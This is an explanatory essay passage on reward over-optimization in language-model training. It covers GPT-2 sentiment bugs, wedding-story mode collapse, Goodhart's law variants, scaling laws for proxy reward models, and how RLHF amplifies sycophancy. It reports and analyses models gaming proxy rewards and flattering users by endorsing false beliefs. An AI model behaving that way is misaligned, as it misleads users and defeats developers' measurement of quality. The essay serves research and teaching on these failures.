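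Ziegler and colleagues call the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model that can identify the best of four continuations can also be used to find the worst, and the penalty keeps the text fluent whether training raises or lowers the reward. Sign errors are easy to make, and the paper's own formula for the reward model's loss, which training is supposed to minimize, is missing a minus sign.

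### The wedding parties

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, described a further case at OpenAI to another researcher, who published a version of it in 2022. This second-hand account includes no samples, settings or measurements. According to the account, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the model's stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the opening. They usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding. The team tested the model only on openings from fiction.

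If the account is right, a sentiment predictor that was slightly more confident about weddings than about other happy events would be enough to explain it. The reward applies to each story separately, so it doesn't fall when the model writes the same one every time. A KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this. If one in a thousand of the base model's stories reached a wedding, a policy that always reached one could have a KL divergence from the base model of as little as 6.9 nats, within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment.

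Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*. It is harder to notice than gibberish, which is obvious from a single sample. Someone might think one wedding story perfectly good and see the problem only after reading several.

Mode collapse can have causes other than reward training. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects its author's earlier claim that reinforcement learning had made an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 give nearly the same answer to many different questions. OpenAI had trained that model to imitate text written by people and model outputs that labellers had given top marks. Some of those outputs came from earlier trained models, so text-davinci-002 may have inherited its habits from them. The correction still lists the wedding parties as a case in which reinforcement learning seems to have been responsible.

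### Rewarding the listener's mood

The KL penalty in the GPT-2 experiment came from *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which rewarded chatbots for a different kind of sentiment, the feelings that users expressed in their replies. The researchers put more than 40 chatbots on a website, collected 14,232 exchanges with people, and trained new bots on this fixed record before letting anyone talk to them.

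The reward gave a bot points when users wrote positively, moved from negative to positive, typed more words, kept the conversation going, or laughed, which the program measured by counting each "ha". The bot also earned points for staying close in meaning to what the user had written and for asking questions. The reward for questions depends only on what the bot writes, and Jaques and colleagues warned that a bot could easily exploit it.

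One bot trained without a KL penalty asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote more natural sentences and became polite and cheerful, presumably because users in the recorded conversations had reacted well to cheerfulness. One greeted a user with "i'm so happy that you're not alone".

Paid testers rated the bots from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The totals, out of 35, were about 14 to 15 for bots with the penalty and about 11 to 12 for those without. Jaques and colleagues also trained separate bots on one reward at a time, all with the penalty:

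| Single reward | Total rating out of 35 |
|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.4 |
| Asking questions | 14.7 |
| Words typed by the user | 13.7 |
| Conversation length | 13.6 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 13.0 |
| User's laughter | 13.0 |

The sentiment reward ranked first, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that signals users give unprompted work better than feedback buttons, which users rarely pressed. But the margins of error overlap for every reward in the table, so the ranking is weak evidence.

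The paper's more important comparison, given in a footnote, is between the new bots and the original chatbot, which had no reward training. The new bots drew more positive reactions from users, so the training succeeded by its own measure, but they did not get better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to rewards that don't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

### Film reviews as a test bed

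Researchers later turned positive text into a standard test for new training methods. The best-known example is Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, whose method, DPO, trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model or PPO. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward is on the left:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

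*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when the method compares two continuations of the same prompt. The method can therefore calculate how much better one continuation is than the other from the policy's own probabilities, and training can adjust those probabilities directly until they fit people's choices. When β is 0.1, for instance, the policy predicts a 73 per cent preference for one text over another once training has multiplied the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000.

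To test DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to finish IMDb film reviews positively. They used a sentiment classifier both to choose the preferred continuation in each pair and as the true reward in the evaluation, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the base model. Across 22 training runs, DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

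The researchers treat the classifier's score as the goal itself rather than a proxy for it, so a higher score at the same distance is better by definition. This makes the test a fair way to compare optimizers, but it can't show whether the reviews are any good. The winning method may only be better at finding text that the classifier scores highly.

Researchers were still using film reviews in this way in 2025 and 2026. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) repeats the DPO set-up, including its choice of GPT-2, to study which pairs of answers are most worth labelling. Other work keeps the task but uses newer models. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tests an alternative to PPO on a Llama model with one billion parameters, and *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) tests a less compute-intensive training method on one with eight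 billion.

Some researchers also use the classifier to simulate people who disagree or are hard to please. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests whether training can serve both a majority that only wants short reviews and a minority that wants them short and positive. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds random noise to the classifier's scores to imitate human choices, and lets the simulated labeller reject both continuations. The option to reject both gives the reward model a fixed reference point for what is acceptable, which ordinary comparisons don't provide.

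*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) comes closest to the sentiment neuron. It takes a model already trained with DPO on film reviews and changes its hidden states as it runs. Changing them throughout the text raised the sentiment score substantially, but the strongest settings also moved the model further from the original DPO model. Changing them only while the model processed the prompt had a smaller effect and kept the model close to the original.

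## Why a higher score can mean a worse result

A KL penalty kept Ziegler and colleagues' model from writing gibberish, but it would not necessarily keep a model from ending every story at a wedding. The formula for the optimal policy under this penalty shows why.

### The best policy under a penalty

For any one prompt, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty, here written π\*, gives each text *y* the probability

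π\*(*y*) = ρ(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where ρ is the base model and *Z* again makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this as DPO does, so that *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/ρ(*y*)) + β log *Z*, and put the result into the penalized reward, *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)), of any policy π. Then ρ cancels:

average penalized reward = β log *Z* − β · KL(π, π\*)

Training can't change *Z*, because *Z* depends only on the base model, the reward and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

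This reweighting of the base model multiplies the odds between two texts by exp(difference in reward/β), so halving β squares that factor. Even a huge factor may leave gibberish rare because it starts with almost no probability, whereas text about a wedding party starts with much more.

Suppose a storytelling model can end a story in three ways. The true value of each ending is how highly readers would rate the story, and training does not use this value.

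| Ending | Base probability | Sentiment reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm | 0.29 | 2 | 2 |
| Wedding party | 0.01 | 6 | 0 |

The formula then gives these results:

| Training | Ordinary, warm, wedding (%) | KL divergence (nats) | Mean reward | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70, 29, 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| β = 4 | 57, 39, 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
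| β = 2 | 41, 47, 12 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| β = 1 | 10, 31, 59 | 2.21 | 4.14 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 0, 1, 99 | 4.51 | 5.96 | 0.02 |

The reward keeps rising as β falls, but the value peaks at about 1.37, near a β of 2.7, and then collapses. Mild training mostly turns ordinary endings into warm ones, which are better by either measure. But at β = 1 the formula multiplies the weight of a warm ending by about 7 and that of a wedding by about 403, so weddings become more likely than warm endings, even though warm endings were 29 times as likely before training. All of this happens well within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment.

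A developer who tested this reward beforehand would probably have approved it. In the base model's output, reward and value have a correlation of 0.69, and a sample of fifty stories has a 60 per cent chance of containing no wedding at all. In the output of the policy trained at β = 1, the correlation is −0.85. (More pressure raises the average value only while reward and value are positively correlated in what the policy currently writes.)

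With best-of-N, the value also rises and then falls, but its peak is higher. In this example it climbs to 1.79 at best-of-8, then drops to 1.05 at best-of-64 and 0.15 at best-of-256. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether a wedding outscores a warm ending by four points or four hundred, whereas the exponential formula is very sensitive to that margin.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

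The wedding endings show only one way a proxy can diverge from its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a feed scores 500 posts by how much someone will enjoy them, and each score is the true enjoyment plus a random error. The top post is probably both good and overrated. Gao and colleagues show that if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, a post's expected true advantage over the average is its apparent advantage multiplied by the true values' share of the total variance. If values and errors vary equally, a post that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average. A higher score still means a better post on average, so this kind of noise can't cause over-optimization by itself.

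Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to discount a high score. Discounting corrects the operator's expectations, but it changes which post comes first only if some scores are noisier than others.

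In *extremal* failure, the highest scores occur in cases where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that happened to fit ordinary cases, like the review classifier that gave GPT-2's gibberish a near-perfect score. Or the world may work differently at the extremes. For example, an extra half hour of viewing may well indicate enjoyment when someone has watched for half an hour, but insomnia when they have been watching since midnight.

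*Causal* failure happens when the proxy and target are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't improve the target. People talk longer with a chatbot they like, so conversation length may track enjoyment quite well. But a chatbot that ends every message with a question will also have longer conversations, even if users don't enjoy them more. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises test scores by altering the marks.

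*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals. If a feed rewards replies, people who want an audience will post "Comment YES if you love your mother". Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its own reward model. They thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

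The remedy depends on the kind of failure. More ratings reduce noise, and examples of strange text may help with extremal failure. But an operator has to lengthen some conversations to find out whether doing so makes people happier, because more records of long, happy conversations won't show whether the length caused the happiness.

### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers need to measure the target many times during training to trace how it rises and falls, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgments for its InstructGPT models, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,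 on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score during training.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with two formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

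The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, *a* is how fast optimization helps at first and *b* is how fast the benefit erodes. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

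Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions then held for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula is right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed as the proxy grew, while *b* fell smoothly. Small changes in *b* have a large effect. If *a* is 1, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the gold score's peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20, and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a better position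 and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a KL penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other runs. The three-ending example behaves the same way because β only determines the row of the table where training stops.

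KL divergence is also an unfair way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed much more of it than best-of-N for the same gain or loss in gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

They read *a* as reflecting regressional failure and *b* as mostly extremal failure, which fits the fact that simple noise can't make the gold score fall. If *a* and *b* stay constant, dividing the same distance into *k* stages and training a new reward model for each adds *b* · *d* · log *k* to the final score. Going from one stage to two then helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes shrinking gains from each round of retraining.

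The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is another reward model with the same kind of architecture as the proxy, not a person. The curves measure how far the proxy departs from that model, so they leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, such as the one that led GPT-2 to produce copied summaries.

### Later tests, and other shapes

Methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that win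 rates rise and then fall. Correcting the training for answer length did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no method can gain more on average than

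σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. If *pM* is 1,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, so letting the policy move more than 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling. A developer with little data should therefore stop early, and the sensible stopping distance grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

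Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise it by only 41 per cent. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log *M* explained 99.0, so the data barely distinguish the two. A straight line explained only 57 per cent, which rules out anything like steady growth. The pattern was much the same with best-of-N, with the exponential reweighting formula, and with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's verdict.

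The theory behind this rule predicts that the true reward levels off as optimization increases, but doesn't fall. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so optimizing it harder can't lower the true reward on average. Trained reward models, however, evidently estimate that expectation incorrectly for unusual text.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak in the true reward. A proxy that scores every text exactly ten points too high still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and lists four possible courses for the true reward, from an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025): steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The three story endings can produce all four. The table below keeps the rewards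 and probabilities the same and changes only the true values of the endings.

| True value of ordinary, warm, wedding | No training | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.70 | 2.48 | 2.99 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.86 | 2.97 |

The mean reward is identical in all four rows, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell which row describes the model. If the bottom row does, a developer who stopped at the first sign of harm would miss most of the benefit.

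### Errors too large for the penalty to contain

In the three-ending example, a wedding earns 6 points. Much larger errors would be a different problem, even if far rarer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which increasing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed at its extremes.

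*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to the KL penalty. It treats the reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day's return can outweigh those of a year of ordinary days.

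Suppose that reward errors above *x* have a probability of 1/*x*³ in the base model's output, so about one text in a billion has an error of around 1,000. A policy that produces such a text 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise copies the base model, gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With errors of a million, a policy can gain the same 10 points by producing one such text in every 100,000, at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were exp(−*x*) instead, an exponential tail, either policy would need a divergence of about 10 nats.

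With heavy-tailed errors, then, a policy can earn any average reward, however high, while staying as close as you like to the base model. Readers would get the base model's ordinary stories nearly every time, and the training records would show a triumph. Raising β doesn't help. In the reweighting formula, *Z* becomes infinite for every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach. (Strictly, a model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so some text has the highest reward. The result matters in practice if that reward is enormous.)

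Kwa and colleagues also prove that if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as β shrinks towards zero.

The independence condition is harder to meet than it looks. In one counterexample, true value follows a bell curve and the scorer makes mistakes only on middling texts, those within one standard deviation of the average. These mistakes average out to zero, and the scorer rates every excellent text correctly. Yet a text with a score of 10 is almost certainly a middling one whose score was raised by a mistake, because texts that deserve a 10 are much rarer than middling texts with errors that large. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average true value back down to that of the base model.

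To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the other, Starling, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The rewards looked close to a bell curve in most tests, including one on 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Starling's rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that Starling scored too highly found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The models were small and the search was limited, but the results suggest that catastrophic errors of this kind aren't common in ordinary reward models.

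Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make text worse. This would fit the gibberish well. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case but can cause other errors. A trading program with capped rewards would get the same reward whether it lost a little or everything. For sentiment, a developer could replace the log odds with the classifier's probability, which can't exceed 1, but GPT-2's gibberish would still have scored 0.9997. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty instead. It proves that a penalty based on Rényi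 divergence limits the reward a policy can gain from heavy-tailed scores. Such a penalty can count large increases in the probability of rare texts much more heavily.

### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can also measure some of what matters perfectly and ignore the rest, whereas the proxies discussed so far were faulty estimates of all of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a person who cares about several attributes of the world, a machine that optimizes only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs between them.

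One example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Optimization raises the two rewarded attributes and lowers the other two.

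| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, the feed has plenty of diversity, so trading some of it for revenue and quality is worthwhile. Near the end, diversity and well-being each fall by a full point for a gain of only 0.07 of a point each in revenue and quality. This happens even though the reward measures revenue and quality without error.

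Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a much stronger general result. Whichever attributes the designers leave out, fully optimizing the rest eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The proof assumes that the person wants more of every attribute, and that more of one eventually means less of another. It also assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns usually ensure. The optimization must continue to its limit, and some neglected attribute must be able to get very bad. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because I let nothing fall below zero.

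Relaxing the assumptions gives better results. If the machine can hold every neglected attribute fixed and the reward values the others correctly, every gain in reward is a real gain. But this would require someone to protect many attributes that nobody has written down.

The designers can also reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment, let the machine run briefly and then revise the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the machine sacrifices neglected attributes only to improve rewarded ones and the world changes slowly compared with the revisions. If the machine may waste resources arbitrarily, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Improvement is guaranteed only while the rewarded attributes matter more than the neglected ones. In the table, that stops being true when all four attributes reach 5, where the total of 20 is the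 highest possible, so the designers would have to stop the machine there. To recognize that point, they would need at least a rough measure of well-being, but they had left well-being out of the reward because they had no measure of it.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

A simplified reward, or proxy, can score one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy *hackable*. They prove that if every policy is possible, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it scores all policies the same, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

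A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still give a worse policy a higher score. Suppose dull, pleasant and superb stories are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. A policy that writes superb stories 40 per cent of the time and dull ones otherwise has an average score of 1.2 but an average worth of only 0.8. A policy that always writes pleasant stories has a score and a worth of 1. The first policy scores higher only because the proxy slightly overrates superb stories. This applies to language models because they choose their outputs at random.

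Limiting attention to policies that already score well on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is both safe and informative, though it may be hard to find. Their example is a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms. If all three rooms matter equally, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is not safe because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

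Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable for giving a low score to an excellent policy that training would never have found, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking. The theorem shows that the reward alone can't guarantee safety, so safety has to come from limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

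*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The sentiment reward for the three endings is still hackable by this definition. It correlates well with value in the base model's stories, but the policy that maximizes it always writes a wedding, which is worth 0, compared with 1.28 for the base model. The policy trained at β = 4 stops far short of that maximum and is worth 1.35.

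## How rewarding approval produces flattery

A sentiment classifier scores only the words of a text, but a person rating a chatbot's answer also has their own beliefs, which their question often reveals. Suppose someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The chatbot could warmly agree and describe how this supposedly happens, or it could explain that muscle and fat are different tissues and neither turns into the other. The second answer is correct, but the person may well give the first a thumbs-up.

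An answer can please its reader without being cheerful. For example, someone convinced that their colleagues despise them may welcome an answer that agrees. Rewarding approval therefore encourages *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what accuracy or good judgment supports.

### Raters and reward models in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behaviour in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

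To find out whether human feedback encouraged flattery, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic used to train models to be helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

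A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the agreeing answer, because the correction gave no reasons and the researchers had picked the most convincing of 4,096 agreeing answers. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

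Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so some of their errors probably came from not knowing the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not test people who held the misconceptions themselves, who might have chosen the correction less often.

Harder optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, and adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input worked even better. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more biased feedback and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before this stage began, so reinforcement learning can't be its only source.

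### When optimization increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a learned reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes sycophancy worse. They define a policy's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the user's false stance, across prompts in which the user states or implies something false. This definition excludes excessive praise and ordinary ignorance, which produces wrong answers even when the user has given no hint of a belief.

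Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses the false stance and 0 if it doesn't. The reweighting formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives, for each prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/β)) / *Z*

The covariance is taken over the base model's answers and is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(*r*/β), where β is still the penalty coefficient. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this coefficient, the strength of optimization, so their β of 10 is a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

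Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If the base model agrees with probability *p*, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*r*/β) over its agreeing and correcting answers, then

change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Suppose the base model agrees 30 per cent of the time that muscle turns into fat, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. At a β of 1, agreement rises to 54 per cent, and at a β of 0.5 it rises to 76 per cent.

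Shapira and colleagues note that a base model confident in its own knowledge is barely affected, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. This holds only when optimization is mild. With the same one-point advantage, a model that initially agrees 1 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 2.7 per cent of the time at a β of 1, but 99.6 per cent at a β of 0.1, where optimization is stronger.

Under weak optimization, when β is large, the change is approximately

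*p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

A small amount of training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. This difference, the *mean reward gap*, is easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the effects of stronger optimization, which favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the base model agrees half the time and every correction scores 1. The most eloquent tenth of the agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0, so agreeing answers average 0.5. Agreement falls to 49 per cent at a β of 4, but as β decreases and optimization gets stronger, it rises to 56 per cent at 2 and 85 per cent at 1. A developer who checked the average reward, or stopped after a short trial run, would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

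Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of its exponentiated reward. If *U* is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, agreement changes by *N* · Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1)). As *N* grows, only the answers near the top of the ranking matter.

### How labellers' bias enters the reward

A reward model learns the reward gap between agreement and correction from people's choices. Shapira and colleagues take all the pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, and average the log odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing one. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the standard model, this average equals the mean reward gap. If labellers preferred the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time in every such pair, the gap would be one point, as in the muscle example.

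Even a slight bias can have a large effect. A 52 per cent preference for agreement in every pair gives a reward gap of 0.08 points, but at a β of 0.05 that gap would raise agreement from 30 to 68 per cent.

Agreement can win most comparisons, however, and still have a lower average reward than correction, because a few overwhelming losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 95 per cent of agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent are so bad that they lose 9,999 times in 10,000. Agreement wins 57 per cent of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower.

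Real preferences won't fit the model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If all actual and predicted probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a bias in log odds above 0.22 still guarantees that agreement has the higher average reward. A bias of 0.22 corresponds to a preference for agreement of about 56 per cent in every pair.

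The bias favours whatever the user believes, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users could still train a model to agree with both groups. Labellers may reward agreement because they find supportive answers kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Thumbs-up ratings work this way, including those used in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

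### A penalty for agreeing

If a developer can detect agreement with false claims, the obvious remedy is to subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty, λ, that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

λ = max{0, β log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

In the muscle example, λ is one point, which cancels the advantage and returns agreement to 30 per cent. In the example with a few eloquent answers, λ is about 1.8 points at a β of 1, even though agreeing answers have the lower average reward. Training with this penalty produces the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. A single penalty shared by all prompts is more practical, but it guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average.

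The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base model. It also requires a program that can identify which prompts contain a false claim and which answers endorse it. That is hard when a user merely implies a belief, or when an answer goes along with it without comment. Training would favour answers whose agreement the program missed, so the program would become another proxy that the model could exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

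### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues did test the diagnosis, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, including the one about muscle. In these prompts, a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

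The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. When the researchers applied best-of-N to another model's answers, sycophancy rose with *N* on these prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Training that other model with PPO also made it more sycophantic.

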